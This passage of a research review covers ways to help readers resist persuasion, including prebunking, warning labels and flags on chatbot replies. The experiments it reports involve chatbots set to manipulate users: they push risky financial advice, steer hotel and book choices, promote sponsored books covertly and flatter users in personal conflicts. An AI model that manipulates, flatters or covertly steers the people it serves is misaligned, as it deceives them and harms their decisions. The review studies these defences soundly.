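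We would expect this if using a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false. The skill could help a little more in ordinary news feeds than it did here, because false stories there may use emotional manipulation more often than true ones.

Pennycook and colleagues also tried pairing the video with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws attention to whether things are true. The combination did improve people's judgement of truth, by raising their belief in true headlines. In the podcast interview *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains that such prompts are based on the idea that people who share things online often aren't thinking about truth, although they care about it. The result fits the gain that Guo and colleagues' simulated readers made from a similar reminder, so an assistant that teaches techniques should include an accuracy prompt in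 every lesson.

Results also vary by lesson. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) tested three videos about logical fallacies. Viewers of each became better at detecting the fallacy it covered, but only the video on the straw man improved discernment. The one on moving the goalposts (changing the standard of proof after somebody has met it) seemed to make people distrust relevant content in general. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that a lesson on accuracy made participants slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but no better at judging the other kinds of statement the study tested.

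### Does the lesson carry over to real feeds?

In most of these experiments, people were asked directly whether a post was manipulative or reliable. Dana would have to think of that question herself when she opens her e-mail.

Two studies used simulated social media feeds to get closer to ordinary reading, and their results differed. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 British adults and recorded what they engaged with. Inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than labelling the posts as false did. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, examined whether people who can recognise emotional manipulation when asked also notice it unprompted and disengage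 from it. They found that inoculation had limited effect.

Researchers showed young British adults on Instagram a 19-second advertisement about fearmongering that used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". They then polled users about a different manipulative headline. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, published in January 2026, reports that 59.6% of those who had seen the video identified the manipulation, compared with 38.2% of those who hadn't. Five months later the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

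That is a far larger effect than the one on YouTube, and the design probably inflated it. Users counted as treated only if they watched at least half of the video, which 12% of the people it reached did. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already have been better at spotting it. The poll offered only two answers, at most about 1% of users responded, and the control group answered correctly less than half the time. The researchers also don't know whether the same people answered both polls.

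Neither the YouTube nor the Instagram study measured what people later shared. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by advertising the emotional-language video on Twitter (now X) to users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. Afterwards, about 0.47% of the links shared in both the treated and control groups led to unreliable sites. The researchers saw no meaningful change in the emotions people expressed or reposted.

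But the study could hardly have found one. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and filled the rest of the audience with other users. Only a quarter of the targeted people saw the video, so it reached at most 7.5% of the accounts under observation. If the video had cut viewers' emotional posts by a tenth, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 1%. The researchers say the result reflects a failure to deliver the lesson and isn't evidence that the lesson is ineffective.

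Even a perfectly delivered video might not change sharing much. The Twitter researchers note that few people share misinformation at all, and that many who do act out of political motives or habit, which a lesson on emotional language doesn't address. Such a lesson may be more likely to help Dana, because she has nothing to gain from being deceived by a charity.

### How quickly the effects fade

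*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 people over time. Text and video lessons could still work after a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders of the lesson helped restore its effects. The team concluded that people lose their resistance mainly because they forget what they learned.

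Other estimates differ a good deal. The Twitter researchers cite work in which the effect of the emotional-language video wore off within 48 hours, even on the simple task of recognising the technique. In an earlier study of Bad News, the effect was negligible after nine weeks unless participants had taken repeated tests in between. The tests probably worked as reminders, so a study that retests its participants can make a lesson look more durable than it would be for somebody who sees it once. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, the players in that study had become more suspicious but no better at telling true news from false, and it was the suspicion that faded.

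The five-month result from Instagram is the outlier. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a lesson on one technique is easier to remember than a lesson on six. They also acknowledge that the users who answered the later poll may have been the more motivated ones.

Accuracy prompts wear off much faster than lessons. The Twitter researchers estimated that the effect of a single prompt lasts between a few seconds and an hour. So in the combination that worked for Pennycook and colleagues, the part that turned recognition into better judgement may be the first to fade. Dana could watch a video in January and still spot a fear appeal in February, but have nothing to remind her that the appeal might be true. An assistant could solve this by repeating the accuracy prompt whenever she opens a message.

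### A notice before a chat

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested forewarning on 3,208 Americans talking with AI chatbots. Each participant gave an opinion on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with a language model instructed to change it, and then gave the opinion again. The model argued against the participant's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

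Before the chat, some participants read a notice of fewer than 60 words. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present information selectively, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". The notice included no weakened example or refutation, so it was forewarning rather than inoculation.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the notice reduced the model's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5, and the notice reduced its influence by 3.2 points. Combining the results topic by topic, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%.

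"About half" may be slightly too high. The combined reduction was 2.06 points, and opinions in the control groups moved by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the two experiments differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain. But some of that movement had nothing to do with the chatbot, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and no warning could prevent that. The effect is still substantial for a notice that takes twenty seconds to read.

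The second experiment also had a group who read the same notice plus a sentence revealing which answer the chatbot had instructions to push. The reduction was 3.5 points with that sentence and 3.2 without it, which is not a detectable difference. The chatbot argued openly, so most people could probably tell which side it was on after a message or two. That may be why the sentence added less than the persuasion knowledge model might lead one to expect. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable benefit, because the true difference could be around three points in either direction. Knowing the aim might matter more with a chatbot that hides it, like the one in the DISARM study.

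Some participants who had just read about AI manipulation may have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds. This is less of a problem in the first experiment, which measured attitudes partly by asking participants to choose which of two charities should receive a $100 donation.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that every chatbot in the study was used to persuade, and nobody talked to an honest one. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. But other researchers have found that AI chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and if a notice before every chat halved that effect too, it would weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should test this.

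Advance briefings don't always help in chats. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had a cartoon dog brief some people before they used a manipulative chatbot. They found no significant drop in how often those people followed the chatbot's advice, though each group had only about 30 people.

### Lessons that an AI system writes or teaches

Researchers made the games and videos above by hand, but a language model could write a new lesson for each person in seconds and update it as persuaders change their methods. The lesson that Guo and colleagues tested is a step in that direction, since it came from a list of strategies that a language model had helped compile.

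Komissarov describes a course for adults learning to use AI, co-taught by a voice agent running on Anthropic's Claude models. The course uses inoculation to prepare learners for the AI's own failures. Learners meet failures such as invented citations and flattering agreement in small doses, and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or take it to a human expert. Komissarov expects them to go from enthusiasm through disillusionment to a more measured trust, and argues that hearing about the failures is no substitute for being caught out by one.

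Komissarov's evidence is informal observation of students, with no control group, and Komissarov describes applying inoculation to AI as empirically untested. The students' growing caution could come from the course or just from using AI for several weeks. A study that randomly assigned students to the AI-taught course or a human-taught version would show what the AI instructor contributes, and adding a group with no course would show what the teaching contributes.

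An assistant might show Dana an invented appeal from a donkey sanctuary with a midnight deadline, explain that the sanctuary set the deadline itself, and add that the donkeys may still need the money. It could send a different example a month later as a reminder. Reasonable evidence supports teaching a single technique with a harmless example, including a line about accuracy, and repeating the lesson. But that evidence comes from headlines and political chats, and it is uncertain how much of it would apply to an e-mail about her local hospital.

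## Do warnings shown while people read change what they believe and do?

A flag appears beside the charity's midnight deadline as Dana reads it, so she doesn't have to remember an earlier lesson. Researchers have mostly tested such warnings on social media posts and in chatbot conversations, not on e-mails, and the effects range from large to almost none.

### Labels on social media posts

*What's in a Label?* (Jose, Geeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,187 people. The researchers added indicators to posts that used propaganda techniques, such as fallacious reasoning or emotional appeals, and asked participants how they would engage with the posts. People were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share a post if it had an indicator. For example, if 24% said they would share a post without an indicator, about 10% would say so with one, or about 12% if the figure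 is an odds ratio, as such figures often are. Sharing intentions also depended on participants' political affiliation.

That is a large effect, but it concerns what people say they would do with posts that used a technique. An assistant will also flag sound posts, either by mistake or because sound posts use techniques too. If labels cut the sharing of those posts by the same factor, they would reduce the spread of accurate information as well as propaganda.

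In *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025) put warnings about manipulative content on both true and false health posts and surveyed 945 Americans, whose reactions differed with the type of label. Including true posts means researchers can tell whether a warning makes people more like Mira, who rejects mainly false claims, or more like Tom, who rejects nearly everything.

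Warnings about emotional wording may also correct less false belief than their designers expect, because readers already seem to discount such wording. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how emotional a false headline was while keeping its factual claim the same. Without a fact-check, people believed the more emotional version less. A flag on "someone on your street will die" could therefore lead Dana to discount the sentence twice, while the calm version of a false claim, which people are more likely to believe, would get no flag. But these experiments used only false headlines, and readers may treat emotional true ones differently.

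The reason given on a warning label can change its effect. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) reports two experiments on labels that software attaches to suspected misinformation, rather than to persuasion techniques. A generic label lowered people's intention to comment on a post and seemed to lower their intention to share it, but had no clear effect on their intention to like it. When the label gave a reason based on how the post had spread, people were more willing to share the post than when the label was generic or gave a reason based on knowledge or the source. They were also more willing to share such a post if it matched their politics. An assistant that explains each flag could similarly weaken its own warnings if readers find the explanations unconvincing.

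Some evidence about real behaviour comes from a Facebook label that identifies a source instead of a technique. In June 2020 the company began marking posts from pages controlled by certain governments, including those of Russia and China. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* combines two randomised experiments with Facebook data from before and after the change. Sharing of labelled posts fell by 34% and likes by 46%, according to Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement*. Other changes on Facebook over the same period may explain part of the drop.

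In the experiments, the labels reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese posts only among people who noticed the labels. People responded positively to posts labelled as coming from Canadian state-controlled media, so the same wording that put readers off some countries' posts may have reassured them about another's. A "flag-waving" label might likewise appeal to patriotic readers.

### Flags on a chatbot's replies

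The largest effect comes from DISARM, the interface that tags a chatbot's manipulative replies. In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues asked 488 Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how true they thought eight statements were, and how confident they felt. Each person then chose a topic from the statements they had rated low and felt unsure about, and sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. DISARM's notice and tags appeared from the third reply onwards for 238 participants, and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window.

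Without DISARM, the average rating of the chosen statement rose from about 37 to 53, a belief shift of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim. With DISARM, it rose from about 36 to 39, a shift of 3.3 points. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap between the two shifts was 12.1 points, with a plausible range of 7.9 to 16.3. Individual shifts varied widely, and about 64% of the time a random person without DISARM moved further towards the chatbot's aim than a random person with it.

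Smith and colleagues describe this as 78% less belief shift. The true reduction may be greater, because the chatbot probably did not cause all of the shift in either group. The system offered people topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again. If that accounted for three points of the shift in each group, the flags would have blocked nearly all of the chatbot's effect.

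The flags also made people trust the chatbot less and see its advice as more biased. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without, and perceived bias averaged 5.6 with DISARM and 4.3 without. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, which for the people without flags meant becoming surer of a belief the chatbot had pushed on them.

The flags in this experiment were perfect because DISARM took them from the chatbot's own plan, which an assistant watching an ordinary chatbot can't see. The result therefore shows how much a flawless detector might help. That is a reason to try to build one, but not evidence that current detectors would help as much.

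A more serious gap is that nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot. An interface that made people ignore everything a chatbot told them would also have produced a shift close to zero, so the result can't show whether the flags improved discernment. Orchinik and Rand's tests of a notice shown before a political chat have the same gap. One DISARM result suggests that some distrust does spread to AI assistants in general. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, general trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the flags. Adding a second chatbot that gave sound advice, with a few of its replies flagged by mistake, would show whether users could still learn from it.

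### Imperfect flags on everyday choices

Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured choices instead of beliefs, and their flags came from a real classifier that made mistakes. Their 150 American participants made a decision after each of the ten scripted manipulations in the chats about Paris and the presentation. For example, they chose between two hotels, and the chatbot warmly described the one that cost more and had lower Google ratings. The researchers counted how often participants chose what the chatbot favoured. Participants could also click an icon to flag any message they found manipulative.

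Each of the five groups had 30 people:

| Help from the cartoon dog | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages that participants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing before the chat | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message for practice | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

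After correction for multiple comparisons, only the dismissable warning produced a statistically significant reduction in how often people followed the chatbot. Of the people who got this warning, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of those without help. The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best. They suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

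With so few people, the ranking of the four kinds of help is uncertain. The average for any one group could easily be off by seven points, so the dismissable warning and the briefings may work equally well. Given the group sizes, the 18-point reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8 to 28 points. It is reasonable to conclude that a light warning at the right moment helped, but compulsory replies or briefings may help too.

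The dismissable warnings helped even though about a third of them were false alarms. The researchers counted only decisions that followed a manipulation, so we don't know whether the false alarms did any harm. People also made choices after neutral messages, so a similar experiment could check whether the warnings led them to turn down good suggestions. Participants didn't have to pay for the hotel, and people might examine a real booking more carefully with or without warnings.

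### Accurate warnings that changed little

Flattery is harder to warn about. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. A control group saw no banner, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first only stated that the chatbot was AI, the kind of label that recent bills in the United States have focused on. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

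The basic banner had no detectable effect. The two banners about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective, and their interest in using it again. They didn't detectably change how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People felt as understood and cared for as they did without a banner.

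The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The flattery banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are similar in size, but only the first was statistically significant. The team had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 wouldn't matter, and the plausible range for the second effect extends to about 0.2, so a small useful effect is still possible. Everyone also talked to a flattering chatbot, so the study can't show how much the flattery influenced people or how much of that influence a banner could have removed. The data do rule out an effect close to DISARM's, which was 0.5 standard deviations.

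"Sponsored" labels on a chatbot's recommendations also did little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, after secretly designating a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those books, 61.2% did.

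Another group used the same persuasive chatbot but read a warning that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without the warning and labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of 12 or 13 points to a slight increase. Even the largest of those reductions would leave the chatbot with most of its influence. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison.

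Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label marked a book as promoted without exposing the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Their analysis of the conversations supports this, because the tactics most strongly linked with choosing a sponsored book made the other books look worse, so much of the persuasion was in descriptions of books that had no label. The chatbots attached caveats to those books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way, and wrote an average of about 67 more words about a sponsored book. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the analysis shows an association and not a proven cause. The label also didn't restrain the chatbots, which sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

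Many people may also have understood the label and not minded. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as likely as any others to be worth reading. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. But when the researchers explained the experiment and offered the dollar again, the share keeping their book fell by five points in the group with labels, just as it did in the groups without. People who had seen labels throughout evidently still learned something from the explanation.

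### Why the results differ

The four experiments in conversations differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the warning identified | When it appeared | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (DISARM) | The phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive | From the third reply, on each manipulative reply | Belief shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues (dismissable warning) | The suspected kind of manipulation, with a question to think about | Straight after a suspect message | Steered choices fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
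| Ibrahim and colleagues (flattery banners) | A general tendency of the chatbot | Throughout | No clear change |
| Salvi and colleagues ("Sponsored" label) | Which books the chatbot was promoting | Before the chat and on each promoted book | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which may be chance |

Being specific may matter less in a warning than telling people how the argument could mislead them. The two warnings that worked pointed to a particular message and what was wrong with it. But Orchinik and Rand's notice was entirely general, and it still reduced a political chatbot's influence by between a quarter and a half. It warned that a language model may present information selectively, which gives readers something to look for. Carrella and colleagues' pop-ups about microtargeting each covered one advertisement, but they removed only a small part of its advantage. A label that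 reveals only that someone paid for a message, or chose its audience, doesn't tell readers how the message could mislead them.

Only Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly varied when the help arrived, and their groups were too small to show whether a warning during the chat works better than a briefing beforehand. People may stop noticing a banner that never changes, and Facebook's label had no effect on people who didn't notice it. But people must have read the flattery banners, since their trust in the chatbot fell.

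Timing matters more when the results are applied to e-mail. In a conversation, a warning about the third reply can make someone read the fourth more sceptically. DISARM's users had at least four more messages to send after the first notice, so part of DISARM's effect may have been forewarning. The Larkfield appeal is a single message. If sentence 2 has already alarmed Dana, a flag on it has to undo that impression instead of preparing her for the next one.

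A warning that works by prompting people to find counter-arguments may do nothing when a chatbot tells them something flattering about themselves. Someone could argue against a chatbot's case for a risky investment, but she would have little wish to argue if it told her she had been right in a quarrel with her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people readily accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they would themselves.

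In the Paris and presentation chats, people followed 77% of the suggestions that came with a compliment, the highest rate for any kind of manipulation, and flagged only 4% of those messages. But the suggestions also differed between kinds of manipulation, so the compliments may not explain the high rate. Tagging each flattering sentence in a conversation about a real quarrel would help show whether the problem was the subject of the chats or the vagueness of the banner.

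Inaccuracy can't explain why some warnings failed, because the flattery banners described the chatbot correctly and every "Sponsored" label was right. The dog's warnings helped people despite the false alarms. Still, perfect flags may partly explain why DISARM's effect was so large.

The chatbots also behaved differently. Smith and colleagues instructed theirs to back off when a participant resisted and to stop using a tactic after three tries, so any doubt the flags provoked could make the chatbot gentler and reduce the belief shift further. The book-selling chatbots kept promoting sponsored books beside the labels. A persuader who wants a sale or a vote has little reason to back off, so DISARM's flags might protect people less outside the laboratory.

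### Recognising a technique and resisting it

Whether people spot a persuasion technique does not reliably predict whether they will resist it.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a GPT-4 shopping assistant that quietly favoured one of them. Around 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. About 61% noticed the steering, and it still clearly changed their choices, though it had a stronger effect on those who missed it. The study can't isolate the effect of noticing, because noticing wasn't random and people may have been more likely to notice when the assistant pushed them hardest.

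The "Sponsored" label gives clearer evidence because the researchers controlled who saw it. People averaged 18% without the label and 35% with it on a score for correctly naming the promoted books, but their choices barely changed. Earlier research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can also recognise flattery as insincere and still respond to it.

The reverse happened in the chats with the cartoon dog, where people who received dismissable warnings resisted the chatbot best but flagged hardly any messages themselves. Across all five groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. These figures probably understate what people noticed, because someone the dog has just warned about a message has little reason to flag it too. But at the end, the people who received dismissable warnings rated manipulation as no more present than people without any help did,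 although the dog had warned them about 13 times. The warnings may simply have made them pause before accepting a suggestion.

In the same experiment, briefings before the chat produced the highest rates of flagging, though the differences between groups could be chance. People who did better on a test of telling real news from false flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages but followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human experiences more than any other manipulation, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

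Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them still has to decide what to believe or do. Smith and colleagues read 1,927 messages that people with DISARM wrote to the manipulative chatbot. About 40% contained no resistance, but this overstates how passively people responded to the flags, because up to a third of all the messages were sent before the first flag appeared. When people pushed back, they mostly disputed what the chatbot had told them or asked for something more specific. Fewer than one message in 20 challenged its motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted further towards its aim, but they may already have been easier to persuade.

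Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which learning about an adviser's bias backfired by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. In their own study, the flags changed participants' opinion of the chatbot more than their plans, lowering ratings of its ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and intentions to act on its advice by 0.52.

Participants choosing a hotel may have found it easier to resist the chatbot's suggestion because they had a named alternative and could quickly check prices and ratings. Across the experiment, people followed only 29% of the suggestions where the chatbot favoured a brand, the lowest rate for any manipulation. The note on sentence 3 of the Larkfield e-mail gives Dana a similar advantage, because she learns that the council votes in six weeks and that she can wait. The note on sentence 2 only names an appeal to fear, so she has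 to work out how to respond.

Researchers also need to decide when resistance is the right response. DISARM's chatbot gave harmful advice, so a smaller belief shift was clearly better for the user. But if a flag on the Larkfield appeal led Dana to check the facts and she still gave her £40, the flag would count as a failure in an experiment that measured success by a drop in donations.

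## Do readers come to trust the assistant too much?

DISARM's tags and the "Sponsored" labels on books were always correct, so believing them did no harm, but Dana's assistant will sometimes be wrong, and she won't know when. Overtrust means relying on the assistant more than its accuracy justifies. It is a form of automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, which researchers have also studied in medical diagnosis.

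### Believing a wrong flag

An early experiment tested fact-checks of political headlines, not warnings about persuasion techniques. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 published headlines, half of them true. Some people judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw fact-checks written by people, another saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a third could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks, and a control group saw none.

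ChatGPT was much better on false headlines than on true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

People who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw none. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by about 13 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by about nine.

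ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines may not have helped because people mostly needed help with the true ones. Fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. An assistant that marks only suspicious passages has the same limitation, since it never tells Dana which parts of the e-mail she can rely on.

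ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and its error rate is no guide to current models. People's reactions to its errors are more likely to last, and a newer experiment found similar reactions with short videos. In *Feeling the Facts*, Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) had 34 university staff and students watch two reels of eight clips each, which made true or false claims about everyday subjects such as health and animals. During one reel, participants wore a smartwatch that was meant to vibrate and show a short explanation whenever a clip made a false claim. The researchers scripted the watch's responses to include mistakes and didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

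On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claims fell from 3.6 to 2.4 with the watch, and ended at 3.9 without it. Belief in true claims was about the same with and without the watch. But when the watch vibrated for a true claim, belief in that claim fell by about one point, while belief in the other true claims rose by about 1.5. A false alarm therefore left belief in a true claim about 2.5 points lower than it would have been without the alarm. A correct vibration lowered belief in a false claim by about 1.5 points, and belief in the false claims that the watch missed barely changed.

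These figures suggest that the vibrations do more good than harm only when more than about 63% of them are right (2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 1.5)), assuming that a point of belief wrongly lost matters as much as a point rightly lost. The estimate is shaky because it rests on 31 false alarms on only a few claims. A mistaken "bandwagon" flag is also milder than a mistaken "false" flag. Still, 63% is uncomfortably close to the accuracy of the technique detectors. About 66% of the cartoon dog's warnings were right, as were 54% of the techniques that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed for news articles.

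Errors can also cancel the benefit of warnings. In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) showed 1,004 Americans 18 posts each in imitations of X, TikTok or Telegram. Nine of the posts were misinformation. One kind of warning, which the team calls indicators, resembles the notes on the Larkfield e-mail. It stated that a post was probably false and listed clues such as dramatic background music. When the warnings were always correct, indicators and professional fact-checks made people rate the misinformation as less accurate. In other groups, the warnings missed three false posts and flagged two accurate ones, and they had no significant benefit.

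Part of that loss comes from the missing warnings themselves. If a third of the false posts carry no warning, the average effect on false posts shrinks by a third even if people trust the remaining warnings just as much. The indicators also replaced each missing warning with a message that the post was probably accurate, which is worse than showing nothing. Only about 100 people saw the faulty version of each kind of warning, so the study could have missed a modest remaining benefit. The team deliberately made the warnings wrong on 28% of posts, a higher error rate than that of good recent detectors, so that people would notice the errors.

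### Treating silence as approval

A reader who sees four sentences flagged in a ten-sentence e-mail may conclude that the other six are fine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings, which they named the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes the reasoning behind the effect, which is that people assume unlabelled content has passed a check.

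If an assistant misses many persuasion techniques, the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a sentence contains none. Suppose 30 of 100 sentences use a technique, and the assistant flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.60 and its recall 0.50, which would be good by the standards of the detectors described earlier. Yet 15 of the 75 unflagged sentences still use a technique. The chance that a sentence uses one is therefore 20% if it is unflagged, compared with 30% for all sentences, and a reader who assumes that every unflagged sentence is clean will be wrong about one in five of them.

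The assistant would flag nothing in the council's notice about "overnight services". A reader who has grown used to the assistant might take that as a sign that the notice is fair, or even true, though the assistant would have checked neither.

The smartwatch experiment was a small test of the effect. When the watch failed to vibrate for a false claim, belief in that claim stayed close to its starting level and didn't rise noticeably more than it did among people without a watch. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people fell back on their own instincts. One participant with a background in physics trusted the watch less after wondering why it hadn't reacted to a clip about a car that ran on radio waves. The same participant worried that missed warnings would lead people to accept misinformation by default. The experiment included only 14 missed warnings, so it can't rule out an implied truth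 effect of ordinary size.

The effect remains a reasonable worry, and none of these studies tested it with flags on techniques in e-mails. A designer can reduce the ambiguity with little effort by stating the limits of the check at the foot of the message, for example "Checked for 14 techniques. Facts not checked." That line would help Dana most when the message has no flags.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

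A flag usually comes with a reason, and people may judge the flag by how good the reason sounds. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this with more than 200 people, who answered questions in fields such as medicine, business, mathematics and law after an AI system recommended an answer and explained it. Sometimes the answer was wrong, and the researchers had a language model write a convincing explanation for it. They varied the explanation's type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout.

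They then compared people's trust in the wrong answers with their trust in the right ones, and called the difference the trust miscalibration gap. People reported nearly the same trust in both. Most based their trust on the explanation itself, not on the facts or their opinion of the AI. The most effective explanations for wrong answers resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone, and reasoning suited to the field. People were most vulnerable on harder questions and in subjects that depend on facts, such as medicine. Younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI were more vulnerable.

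An assistant that writes notes for Dana would naturally use that style, since an honest designer would also aim for calm, specific notes with evidence. For example, an assistant might explain the false alarm on the Larkfield solicitor like this: "Appeal to authority. Mentions a legal professional to make the objection seem well founded." That sounds sensible, but sentence 6 mentions the solicitor only because she is doing the work that the money pays for.

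The experiment measured how much trust people reported, not whether they would act on a wrong answer. The researchers also intended to mislead people, whereas an assistant's mistakes are usually accidental, though accidental mistakes can come with plausible reasons too.

Better explanations don't reliably prevent overreliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review earlier research in which explanations made people accept AI recommendations more often, even when the recommendations were wrong. In a series of five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task alone. Dana can reread sentence 6 in a few seconds and see that the note about the solicitor is wrong. A note about an omitted fact is much harder to check, unless it links to the page of the council's plan containing the fact.

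### The Zurich study: does the skill stay in the tool?

Someone who reads with an assistant for months might learn to spot persuasion techniques alone, or might stop trying. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2025), a team that included University of Zurich researchers, used news articles to test whether readers learn to do this. They built a browser extension that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for 14 techniques in text the user selects, then highlights the passages and explains each one. The extension can also add a short summary of relevant facts with links to the sources. The search behind this summary leaves out sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, lists as questionable.

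The team randomly assigned about 500 native English speakers with no background in media or political studies to five groups:

| Group | What they read in the first survey | People in first survey | People a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Article 2 with no help | 100 | 82 |
| Overview | A list of the 14 techniques with examples, then Article 2 | 103 | 86 |
| Flags and explanations | Article 1 with the extension, then Article 2 without it | 102 | 81 |
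| Flags and context | Article 1 with the extension, then Article 2 without it | 101 | 87 |
| Flags, explanations and context | Article 1 with the extension, then Article 2 without it | 100 | 88 |

A week later, everyone read Article 3 without help. After each article, participants filled in questionnaires about how they had thought while reading, which drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They also said whether they thought the article contained propaganda and whether particular statements were propagandistic.

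All three groups that used the extension scored higher on critical thinking than the control group while they had it. The group that got everything had the clearest advantage (p < 0.001), and the group with flags and context had the weakest (p = 0.048). When the three groups read Article 2 without the extension, their scores dropped sharply, and no group differed significantly from any other. The overview of techniques made no significant difference either. People who had used the extension felt more aware of propaganda, but they were no better than the others at identifying propagandistic statements.

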